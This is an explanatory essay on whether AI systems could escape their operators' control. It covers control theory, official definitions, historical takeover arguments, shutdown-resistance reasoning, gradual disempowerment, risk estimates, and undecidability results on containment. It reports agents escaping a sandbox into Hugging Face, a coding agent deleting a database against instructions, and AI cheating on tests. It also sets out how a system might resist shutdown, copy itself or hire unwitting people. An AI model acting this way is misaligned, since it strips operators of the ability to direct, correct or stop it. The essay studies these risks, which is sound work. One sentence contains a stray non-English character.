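# Could machines take over from their human operators? Software faults, malware and the difficulty of shutting automated systems down

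## What it means to control a machine, and to lose control of it

An automated control system senses the state of a process, selects an action and carries it out without a person taking each step. Thermostats, autopilots, lift controllers and the computers that balance electricity grids are examples, as are some recent AI systems. The operator is the person or organisation responsible for running such a system and entitled to stop it. Operators have lost control when they cannot reliably direct, change or stop the system, whatever the cause. A takeover is a narrower case in which the system itself, in pursuit of its objective, holds power that its operators cannot take back.

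"Loss of control" has older and varied uses in engineering. The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collects them from official documents. For a car, it means a rotation that takes the vehicle off the driver's intended path, and for an aircraft, a departure from the intended flight path. In the nuclear industry, it can mean a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source. In each case, somebody was supposed to keep something within limits.

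### The control loop

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an office that should stay within two degrees of 20 °C. If the thermometer (the sensor) reads 17.5 °C, the thermostat (the controller) compares the reading with the target and switches on the heating (the actuator). The room warms, the thermometer registers the change, and the thermostat switches the heating off. Sending the result back to the controller in this way is called feedback. Without it, the heating would run on a timetable regardless of the weather.

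The controller also needs a model of the process, meaning a representation of its current state and how it responds. A thermostat's model consists of its designer's two assumptions, that the reading is the temperature of the room and that heating raises it. If the thermometer is in direct sunlight, it may read 24 °C while the people at the far desks sit at 15 °C, and the heating stays off. Every part works, but the room's temperature is out of control because the model is wrong. Nancy Leveson's accident model treats accidents in general as failures of control loops, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI.

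An electricity grid works on the same principle at a far greater scale. Power stations must generate almost exactly as much as customers are using, because the network stores very little. When demand exceeds supply, the generators slow slightly and the frequency of the current drops below its target, which is 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America. A governor at the power station detects the drop and within seconds opens a valve to let in more steam or water. A slower loop runs through the control centre, where computers gather measurements from substations, calculate the most likely state of the whole network and send new output targets to the power stations. That calculated state is the controller's model, and it can be out of date. If a line has failed and the measurement has not arrived, the computer sends instructions suited to the grid as it was some minutes earlier.

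The people in the control room run their own loop to control the automated system. Their sensors are screens and alarms, their model is what they believe the system is doing, and their actuators are the commands, overrides and switches that let them change or stop it. They can lose control if a screen freezes, just as they can if a switch jams.

### Authority and supervision

Authority is the set of actions a system may take without asking anyone. A thermostat's authority covers one switch. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, accounts or machines so that it can carry out a series of actions towards a goal. It may have authority to answer email, browse the web and change a company's software.

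A system may be able to do things that it is not allowed to do. Stix and colleagues use "permissions" for what a system is allowed to do and "affordances" for the means that its surroundings give it. They cite a coding system that was explicitly told to change nothing but still had the means to make changes, and it wiped a company's entire production database. They recommend the old security rule of least privilege, which is to give a system only the permissions that its task requires.

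Supervision takes three forms:

- A person approves each action before the system takes it, as when an AI agent drafts a payment and waits for a signature. The system can then go no faster than the approver.
- A person watches and can override, as a pilot does with an autopilot. This works only if the person notices the trouble in time and knows what to do about it.
- Nobody watches, as with most thermostats, and everything depends on limits that the designers set in advance.

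A thermostat can safely run unattended because it has so little authority. The concern is with systems that have wide authority and little supervision. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) objects most strongly to systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints, because this could let them override human control. It argues that semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control, offer a better balance of benefit and risk. Regulators have begun to classify systems in a similar way. In June 2026, the Hindustan Times reported, the Reserve Bank of India released draft guidance that would require financial firms to classify models by their autonomy and the actions they can take, and to keep the ability to override, suspend or deactivate them.

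### Safe states, faults and malware

Switching a machine off helps only if it ends up in a safe state, a condition in which it can be left without causing harm, such as a lift standing still with its brakes on. Some machines cannot reach a safe state immediately. An airliner at cruising height, for example, has to be flown to a runway first. A protective system is a separate controller whose only task is to bring a process to a safe state when the process exceeds its limits. In a nuclear reactor, the protective system inserts the control rods when power or temperature rises too far, whatever the main controller is doing.

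A software fault is an error in a program's design or code that produces unintended behaviour under some conditions. A bearing wears gradually, so a spare is probably still sound when the original fails, but a software fault is present in every copy of the program from the first day. For example, a controller that counts milliseconds in a 32-bit counter may fail when the counter returns to zero after 2³² milliseconds, or 49.7 days, if the programmer did not allow for this. A backup controller that started at the same time with the same program will fail with it.

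Malware is software made to act against the interests of whoever owns the machine it runs on, for example by encrypting their files until they pay. Viruses and worms are malware that copies itself. A virus attaches itself to other programs and spreads when people share them, for example by passing round an infected game on a disk. A worm spreads across networks on its own, as the Morris worm did on the early internet in 1988.

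A sandbox is a computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. Web browsers run each site's code in one so that a page cannot read the files on a visitor's disk. Developers also test AI agents in sandboxes. The Indian Express reported in *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* that in July 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI got out of theirs and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

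### Three official definitions

Three definitions of loss of control carry official weight. The first is in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which treats loss of control as a systemic risk that developers must assess and reduce. The second is in the International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The wording below comes from its 2025 edition, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has since succeeded. The UN General Assembly's panel of 40 experts gave the third in its first brief, on the Hugging Face incident, which it announced in the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

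| Source | Wording | Machine concerned | Must control be hard to regain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | General-purpose AI model | No |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 edition | "come to operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control" | General-purpose AI system | Yes |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | "humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system" | Autonomous AI system | No |

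A software fault could stop a pump controller at a waterworks from responding to commands. The pump would keep filling a tank that was already full, and a technician would have to walk to the switchboard and cut the power. Strictly, this would meet none of the three definitions, because an ordinary pump controller follows fixed rules and is not AI.

If an AI agent built on a general-purpose model controlled the pump and failed in the same way, the Safety Report's definition would still exclude the case, because the technician had a clear path to regaining control. The other two definitions depend on how "or" is read in their lists of abilities. If people must have lost every ability listed, the case is excluded because the technician still had the switch, but if losing any one is enough, it counts because nobody could direct the pump. Stix and colleagues read the EU Code in this wider way,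 which arguably covers an AI system that cheats on a test, because the user cannot reliably direct it to do the task. By that standard loss of control is already common, while by the Safety Report's standard no product on the market in 2025 was likely to have caused it. The plain sense used here, in which the operator cannot reliably direct, change or stop a system, includes the pump controller with or without AI.

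### What control requires

None of these definitions explains what control is. Chin and colleagues define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where the outcome is not already certain. Nobody controls the sunrise, for example, because it will happen whatever anyone does. Control in this sense has four requirements.

The operator must be able to set goals and change them later. A firm that no longer knew how to reprogram its warehouse would have lost this part of control, even if it went on shipping parcels for years. The control loop must also work, and it can fail at any stage. Readings can arrive distorted or late, decisions can stall, or the right action can come at the wrong time.

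The third requirement is enough capacity to counter whatever disturbances occur, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety in 1956. Suppose the office building loses 0.2 kilowatts for every degree it is warmer than the air outside, and the heater can supply 5 kilowatts. The heater can then maintain a difference of 5 ÷ 0.2 = 25 degrees, so it keeps the office at 20 °C until the outside temperature falls below −5 °C. On a colder night the office cools below 20 °C, even though the thermostat works and the heater never stops.

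Finally, the parts of a system must have goals that fit those of the whole. A delivery company depends on drivers who want to reach the next stop on time. Chin and colleagues cite Air Canada's chatbot, which offered customers discounts against company policy, as a case of misaligned goals.

Some theorists deny that anyone controls complex social systems. Chin and colleagues discuss Watson and Brezovec, who hold that an outsider can only disturb such a system and should learn to work with its own logic. Chin and colleagues answer that watching how a system behaves and shaping its conditions is very close to what they mean by control. The reply is fair, but it shows that their definition is wide enough to count a farmer who loses a crop to hail as having lost control. The four requirements are good for finding what has broken, but much less useful for telling whether a machine has taken anything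 over.

### Severity and persistence

Losses of control also vary widely in size, and Stix and colleagues propose to grade them by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which requires both preventing the system from doing anything more and halting the process it has already started. At the waterworks, cutting the power stops the controller at once, but if the pump has already pushed contaminated water into the mains, that harm continues.

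They distinguish three grades. "Deviation" covers events that cause some harm and are fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, and perhaps very costly, but still possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be, such as human extinction. The line between Deviation and Bounded is about $1.4 billion in economic damage, a figure adapted from a US government threshold for national-level events.

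To see where the literature falls, they went through 130 works, found 40 scenarios of loss of control and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to price. They placed each on a scale from 0 to 100 with the formula

score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

so that $550 trillion scores 100, $1.4 billion scores 62, and each tenfold increase in damage adds about 6.8 points. The 12 scenarios run from $30 billion to $550 trillion, which means that not one of them is a mere Deviation. Four end in human extinction. The method has a weakness that its makers acknowledge: they had no separate data on persistence and used the same dollar estimate for both scales. The graph therefore cannot show a disaster that is severe but brief, or a small harm that nobody can stop, although such cases are the reason for having two scales.

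### Three routes to losing control

An operator can lose control of a machine because the machine or its software fails, because an outsider takes it over, usually with malware, or because the system pursues its objective against the operator's wishes. These may look identical from the control room, since in each case the machine does not follow the operator's commands, but they need different remedies. Engineers can repair a fault, and security staff can remove an intruder. Neither remedy helps when the system is working as trained but its objective is wrong.

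Better engineering can make that last case worse. According to the UN panel's brief, as quoted by the news site Common Dreams in *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, greater competence tends to reduce ordinary mistakes, but a more competent system will more effectively pursue a goal that conflicts with the user's intentions. Solving the problem of objectives would not prevent loss of control by the other routes, and Stix and colleagues expect occasional plain malfunctions even then.

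Capture does not fit the official definitions well. Read literally, the Safety Report's wording excludes a machine controlled by a hacker, because it is not "outside of anyone's control", even though its rightful operator has lost control of it completely. The House of Lords Library notes that people can also make a system hard to control on purpose, whether to cause harm or to protect the system from interference.

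People can lose control without any machine gaining it. When a pump controller crashes, nobody is in control of the pump. Chin and colleagues point to courts receiving so much fake evidence generated by AI that judges lose control of the work, even though no AI system has acquired a judge's power. Delegation can have a similar effect. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the research institute RAND, describes how thousands of separate decisions to hand a task to AI, each reasonable, could leave no human really deciding anything. He suggests tracking how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks a single system handles.

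## The argument that machines could take over, and the replies to it

The argument that machines could take over from people is older than the electronic computer. In June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer who later became a novelist. Butler, who signed the letter "Cellarius", compared the history of machines with the evolution of animals and concluded that machines were changing much faster. He wrote that people keep the machines that serve them best and build on them, which does for machines what natural selection does for animals. He expected people to end up in the position of horses and dogs, probably treated kindly, since the machines would still need somebody to fuel, repair and build them.

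Butler thought machines would take over through people's dependence on them. More people each day spent their working lives tending machines, and he saw no point at which the trend would stop. He called for the destruction of every machine, and added that if readers thought this impossible, that proved their servitude had already begun. In a later preface to his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler explains that the letter was the first part of the book he wrote. In a chapter called *The Book of the Machines*, a scholar in an imaginary country says he fears none of the existing machines, only the speed at which they are changing, and he wants to restrain them while people still can. His countrymen agree and destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years.

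The mathematician Alan Turing cited *Erewhon* in a 1951 talk called "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory". He argued that machines that could learn would soon outstrip human abilities, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments about AI risk, quotes his conclusion that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In a BBC broadcast, also in 1951, he said that people might keep such machines subservient by cutting their power at the right moments. Turing gave no reason why a machine abler than people would seek control.

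### Speed and literal-mindedness

Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued against the common belief that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it. His evidence in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) was a program that played checkers (draughts). A simple checkers program scores each possible move by adding up quantities such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, each multiplied by a fixed weight, and plays the move with the highest total. A learning program also reviews past games and changes the weights to those that went with winning. The programmer chose the quantities but not the final weights, and after 10 to 20 hours of play the program could beat him.

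Wiener thought that people might eventually understand any machine, but that they could not stop it if they understood it only after it had finished its work. He compared them to a driver who reacts too slowly to avoid a wall. A car at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres a second, so a driver who takes a second and a half to react travels about 42 metres before touching the brake. He also compared operators who lack information to patients with locomotor ataxia, who have sound muscles but cannot stand because they cannot feel where their limbs are.

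Wiener also worried that a machine might be given the wrong objective. Designers could not train a machine for nuclear war on past nuclear wars, so they would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points but sacrifice the country's survival. Wiener compared this to the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and nearly drowns because he does not know the spell to stop it. Similarly, a bottle factory programmed for maximum production could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener wrote that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

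### Intelligence explosions and chess robots

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, explained how machines might far surpass people. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) pointed out that a good enough machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought this could lead to utopia or to human extermination, depending on the machines, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) nevertheless held that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good wrote that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

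In a conference paper, *The Basic AI Drives*, the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) used the example of a chess-playing robot to argue that an intelligent machine would resist its operators. He claimed that without special precautions the robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources with no regard for anyone's safety. By "drives", he meant tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

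The reasoning uses expected utility. For each action open to it, the robot multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results and takes the action with the highest total. Suppose that the only thing it values is winning games, that it expects to win 1,000 a year for ten years, and that there is a 10% chance that its owner will unplug it tomorrow. The threat costs it 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000 expected wins. Any action that removes the threat at a cost of fewer than 1,000 wins therefore raises its total. In general, if *V* is the value of carrying on, *p* the probability of interruption and *c* the cost of preventing it, resistance pays when

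*pV* > *c*

The robot does not need to fear death to act this way. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), an essay on Omohundro's website, adds that nothing in a simple chess objective counts against murder. By the same reasoning, the robot has grounds to protect its objective, because it would win fewer chess games if somebody reprogrammed it to play checkers. Safeguards may not help much. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk, Omohundro (2009) expected a sufficiently intelligent system to treat any barrier as another problem to solve.

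Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, brought the argument to a wider public. In 2014 he and three physicists, including Stephen Hawking, published a statement that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might be the last (quoted in *Mocking AI Panic*). His book *Human Compatible* (2019) combines Wiener's concern about objectives with Omohundro's about shutdown. For example, a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not then fetch the coffee. Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain what people want and so have a reason to accept correction. He and his colleagues worked this idea out mathematically in the off-switch game.

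### The argument in five premises

Together these writers supply five premises:

1. Operators give machines authority because machines are faster or cheaper than people.
2. Operators who have done so are less able to understand what a machine is doing and to intervene in time.
3. The objective that designers give the machine differs from what people want.
4. A system pursuing an objective has reason to avoid interruption, in the sense that it achieves more of the objective if nobody interrupts it.
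5. The system is able to avoid interruption.

Premises 1 to 3 are enough for operators to lose control and be harmed as a result. The owner of the bottle factory has handed production to a program, cannot see the stock building up, and asked it for bottles when he wanted profit. He goes bankrupt even though the program never resists him and nothing takes power from him.

Suppose the owner finds the full warehouse after a month and orders production to stop. The factory stops, and he has lost a month's bottles. For a takeover, all five premises have to hold, and the program would need both a reason to keep going and a way to do so after the owner has cut it off.

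Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming that the ones before it are true, should therefore give 0.8³ = 51% to the loss of control and 0.8⁵ = 33% to takeover. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a similar calculation with six premises of his own in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). His estimates for each step ranged from 40% to 95% and multiplied to about 5% for an existential catastrophe by 2070, which he later raised to more than 10%. The method makes it easy to see where two people disagree, but it can mislead because people tend to judge each step on its own. If the first four premises came true, very capable machines would have wide authority, and the fifth premise would be more likely than it looks today.

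### Will operators hand over authority?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute the first premise in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to rebuild their work around a new technology before they benefit from it. Adoption is slowest where mistakes can kill people. They also expect firms to withhold authority from AI systems out of self-interest, since a system that its owner cannot control is a bad product. People would increasingly earn their living by specifying tasks for machines and supervising the results.

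One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples suggests that operators are less careful than this. American hospitals relied on a developer's internal tests when they adopted a tool meant to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Researchers later found that it missed two-thirds of the cases. Narayanan and Kapoor think such failures help explain why adoption is slow, but the sepsis case also shows that an organisation can delegate work to a tool before discovering its faults.

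Slow adoption in the wider economy also does not limit the firms that develop AI, which can give a new model wide authority over their own computers on the day they finish it. OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about slow adoption in hospitals and power stations, where regulators and insurers have a say, but a takeover would not require every operator to delegate widely, and one might be enough.

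### Can operators still intervene?

The obvious answer to Wiener's point about speed is that a protective system can stop the machine automatically, because it reacts as fast as the machine it guards. American stock exchanges, for example, suspend trading automatically when the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close. Narayanan and Kapoor list such circuit breakers, along with monitoring, audits and restricted permissions, among many ways of controlling AI that do not depend on getting its objective right.

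These devices work when somebody has identified in advance which quantity to limit. A bottle factory with a reliable trip on its furnace temperature could still go bankrupt from making bottles it can't sell, because nobody set a limit on unsold stock. Engineers can usually list the dangerous quantities for a machine with one job, but an AI agent that writes software, sends messages and spends money can do harm in so many ways that any such list will have gaps.

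A second AI system could monitor the first for anything unusual. This restores some speed, but somebody has to get the monitor's objective right too. The operator also still has to decide what to do after an alert. If the monitor stops an agent halfway through changing a company's payroll, a person has to work out what the agent had done before anyone gets paid. The second premise therefore still holds in a weaker form. Good engineering can keep a machine within known limits at any speed, but operators still won't have time to understand what it is doing.

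### Is the objective wrong?

Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer, was the leading author of checkers programs and so had a professional interest in Wiener's evidence. He replied in *Science* in September 1960 that a machine "does not possess a will" and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that people have not put in (reprinted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that a machine's apparent intentions are its programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by the programmer's rules. He thought that believing otherwise meant believing in magic or thinking that human will is an illusion. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

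Samuel never changed his mind. In comments on Wiener's work for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) described the later warnings as an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He preferred an earlier paper, in which Wiener had said that machines threatened people only as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", and he thought this was still true.

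The third premise requires only a machine that has no will of its own and carries out its programmer's instructions to the letter. Such a machine fills the warehouse with bottles. Samuel had refuted the idea of a machine with mysterious purposes, but Wiener's 1960 examples do not include one, since the broom does what the apprentice told it to do.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a better objection. They argue that a system has to perform well on unimportant decisions before anyone trusts it with important ones, and that a system that takes instructions too literally will fail at the unimportant ones. The behavior of current language models partly supports this. If a model is told to plan production at a bottle factory, its reply will probably include a question about demand, because it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing that people don't want an unlimited number of bottles.

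But tests can only measure behaviour in the conditions that testers create. Wiener chose nuclear war as his example because nobody can practise it for real, and a machine that has learned to win on points will look excellent in every war game. Testing makes crude mistakes in an objective rarer, but it misses those that appear only when the consequences are real. By then, people will have stopped looking for mistakes because the machine has done well for so long.

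### Does the machine have reason to resist?

Omohundro's robot can resist being switched off without a will of its own, so Samuel's denial that machines have a will does less damage to the fourth premise than it seems to. Samuel allowed for "subsidiary intentions", and the robot needs only those. The programmer intends it to win at chess, and it can work out, by rules the programmer supplied, that it must stay switched on to do so. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, said that members of his early audiences stood up red in the face to reject this logic, though his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with it.

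In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued against the view that machines could take over. They argued that people and other animals want to survive because evolution eliminated those that did not. AI systems have not gone through this selection, so LeCun and Zador saw no reason to expect them to have a survival instinct, let alone a desire to dominate. They also held that intelligence is separate from the desire for power, since many intelligent people have little interest in being in charge.

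Russell answered in an online debate that same year with a simple example. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a person may switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the person. If pressing the button carries no penalty, the robot's best strategy is to press it, however small the chance that the person would have interfered, even though Russell gave the robot no instinct for self-preservation. LeCun replied that the robot would have no reason to stay on once it had delivered the coffee, and that designers would be very foolish to build a powerful machine with an open-ended objective and no safeguards. He said designers would add terms to the objective that penalised harm, and correct those terms as they learned from mistakes.

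LeCun wants to make *V* small and *c* large in the inequality above. A machine gains little by resisting for the sake of one cup of coffee, and a heavy penalty for hurting people raises *c*. Both measures work in theory, but somebody has to write the right limits and penalties into the objective. If the penalty covers injuring the owner but not copying the program to another computer, the machine can still resist that way without incurring the penalty. So LeCun's answer to the fourth premise depends on a solution to the third.

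A more awkward objection for Omohundro is that the calculation may not describe existing systems. Developers don't give a language model a utility function like the chess robot's. They train it first to predict text and then to produce answers and actions that score well, and it may pursue a goal persistently in one task and drop it in the next. The calculation shows that resisting shutdown is useful for almost any objective if the system plans ahead to achieve it. Tests of shutdown resistance are needed to find out how often real models behave that way.

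### Could it succeed?

A machine that has a reason to resist is harmless if it has no means of doing so. Omohundro (2013), in *Today's infrastructure is vulnerable*, argued that software had so many faults and such poor security that an autonomous system could find more ways in than human attackers do. He also noted that computers were then mostly separate from physical infrastructure, which limited the damage they could do. Good's intelligence explosion would make the danger much greater, because people would then be trying to contain a system far more intelligent than themselves.

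Narayanan and Kapoor object that this confuses intelligence with power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. A machine gets most of its power from people, who supply accounts, money and equipment and can withhold them. Narayanan and Kapoor would focus on limiting the power people give machines. Butler had noticed a more basic difficulty in 1863, that machines could not reproduce without people. A program can copy itself in seconds, but the copies need chips, electricity and someone to replace the cooling pumps, and an intelligence explosion may need new chip factories that take years to build.

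However, the people who supply a system's power and repair its hardware could help it take over without knowing it. People work for employers they have never met, and a system with money could hire them without disclosing what it was. It could also become much more capable on existing computers, because better software does not require a new factory. These replies make takeover conceivable but not easy, since anyone hired might become suspicious and every payment leaves a record.

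A program that leaves its sandbox has avoided only one restriction. To take over and stay in power, it would have to keep defeating people who had noticed it and were trying to stop it, many of them with AI systems of their own. The fifth premise has the least evidence behind it and is the most likely to look different in a few years, because it depends directly on what machines can do.

### Gradual loss of control through dependence

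A machine needs much less ability to avoid shutdown if its operators depend on it too heavily to shut it down. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe how such dependence could cause people to lose control of their societies without any machine attempting a takeover. Their argument is Butler's, with an economic mechanism in place of his analogy with Darwinian evolution.

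One argument starts from the observation that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people. A government that lives on income tax needs citizens who work, so it has reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. One that lives on oil revenue needs them less, and many oil states treat their citizens worse as a result. If AI did most of the work, every government could be in the same position. Governments might not need soldiers either, and would then no longer risk falling because soldiers refused to fire on a crowd, as more than one regime has.

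Kulveit and colleagues make a similar case for companies, which need workers and customers, and for culture, which has until now needed human authors and audiences. The losses would reinforce each other. Firms that grew rich by replacing people could spend money on changing the law, and AI-written media could make the change popular. A company or country that held back would fall behind those that did not, so each would have a reason to continue even if all of them disliked the likely result. An honest AI adviser would not solve this, because it might warn a chief executive about the danger to society and, in the same report, correctly advise her to automate before her competitors do.

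One objection is that people would still have votes and property. Norway's government still listens to its citizens despite the國's oil wealth, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil. This suggests that good institutions can survive citizens' loss of economic leverage if they are in place first. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they would survive the loss of every kind of leverage at once. No country has tried it, so there is no historical case to test this against. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace of adoption, voters would at least have decades to react while their votes still counted.

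Dependence alone proves less than Butler thought. People cannot give up wheat either, but wheat does not govern them. The danger lies in delegating judgement to machines along with the work. Even then, the result would not be a takeover in the sense used here, because no system would have pursued power as a means to its objective. It would still be frightening for the same reason as a takeover, because people could not get their power back.

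Sudden and gradual takeovers also call for different precautions. A sudden takeover involves a particular system that people can test, restrict and possibly switch off. In a gradual one, the individual systems may pass every test, since each does what its owner wants, and there may never be a point at which anyone has reason to raise the alarm.

### Stated probabilities

Nobody has a track record of forecasting these outcomes, and estimates of their probability differ by a factor of more than a hundred, partly because people are answering different questions. In October 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers. The median answer was 5% for the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Other respondents were asked about the same outcome caused specifically by "human inability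 to control future advanced AI systems". Their median was 10%, even though one cause cannot be more likely than all causes combined. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster, a person with an outstanding record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, told the BBC in December 2024 that he put the chance of extinction within 30 years at 10% to 20%. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", a much vaguer outcome. People also disagree when they answer the same question. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics discuss a single question for eight weeks, and they finished with medians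 of 20% and 0.12% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. Asked about a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the same two groups gave 40% and 30%, so a large part of their disagreement was about timing.

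## What mathematics says about predicting, containing and switching off a program

Forecasters can only guess at such probabilities, but mathematicians have proved some results about which programs people can predict, contain or switch off. The proofs about prediction go back to the 1930s and apply to all computer programs. The proofs about switching off date mostly from the 2010s and apply to idealised machines that choose consistently between outcomes.

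### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem is to find a procedure that correctly determines, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Running the program is not enough, because a program that is still going after a year might stop the next day. For example, a short program can check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Nobody knows whether it ever stops, because nobody has settled Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and states that no such number exists.

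In 1936 Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no such procedure exists. A common version of the proof supposes that one does, called H. A programmer could then write a program called Contrary, which reads the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. If H's output is yes, Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the output is no, Contrary stops. When Contrary is run on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about at least one program.

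Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953 to almost everything else that programs do. His theorem covers any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property. (Properties of the text, such as its length, are easy to check.)

Suppose, for example, that a perfect checker could tell whether a program ever sends an email. For any program T, we could write a new program that runs T without network access and then sends an email. The new program sends its email only if T stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which no program can do for every T. The checker therefore cannot exist. The same construction works for other kinds of behaviour.

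Both proofs assume a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so in principle someone could run a program until it stopped or returned to an earlier state, which would show that it was looping. But one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with 2,467 digits, so this method does not help in practice.

### Detecting every virus

Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, used the same kind of argument to show that no program can detect every virus without error. Fred Cohen, an American computer scientist, counted a program as a virus even if the copy of itself with which it infects other programs is an altered one. His argument has four steps:

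1. Suppose that D is a detector that examines any program and always answers correctly whether it is a virus.
2. Write a program CV, for "contradictory virus", that begins by running D on CV's own text.
3. If D answers that CV is a virus, CV infects nothing. It is therefore not a virus, and D was wrong.
4. If D answers that CV is not a virus, CV infects another program. It is therefore a virus, and D was wrong again.

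CV needs access to its own text, which is legitimate. The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that programs can be written to work on their own text, and the computer scientist Jean-Yves Marion places Kleene's theorem at the core of the study of self-reproducing machines.

Watching what a program does leads to the same problem as reading its text. Cohen's example was a compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can run. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself meets his definition of a virus, and it uses the same system services as any other compiler. To tell whether a particular run is an attack, the detector would have to judge the source code that the compiler receives, which means analyzing a program's text again.

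Cohen showed that every detector can be evaded by some virus, but he acknowledged that any particular virus can be detected. His sample virus wrote "1234567" at the start of every file it infected, so a few lines of code could find that marker and refuse to run the file, until an attacker changed the marker to "123456". He suggested accepting some false alarms and some missed viruses in order to catch many others. Evans (2017) similarly concludes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" and that defenders should look for methods that work well in practice.

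### Containing a superintelligent program

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this reasoning to a machine far more intelligent than people. They call such a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever its program would harm people and lets it act otherwise. The strategy therefore needs a checker that can decide, for any program and input, whether the program will do harm.

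Their proof that no such checker exists uses a program that runs some other program T in isolation and then carries out an action that harms people. The combined program does harm only if T stops, so a perfect checker for harm would solve the halting problem. This is the same proof as the one about emails, except for the final step.

The theorem is correct but has little to do with superintelligence. The proof requires only that the machine can run any computer program, which an ordinary laptop can do. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people run billions of programs without proof that they are safe, and launch phone apps without fear of starting a nuclear war. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligent machine, but this doubt comes from what such a machine could do, not from the theorem.

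This definition of containment is also very demanding, because the control strategy must allow every harmless run as well as block every harmful one. A strategy that blocked everything would prevent harm from any program, but it would not meet the definition. A more useful strategy would run only programs that had been proved harmless, and would sometimes reject a harmless program because no proof was found.

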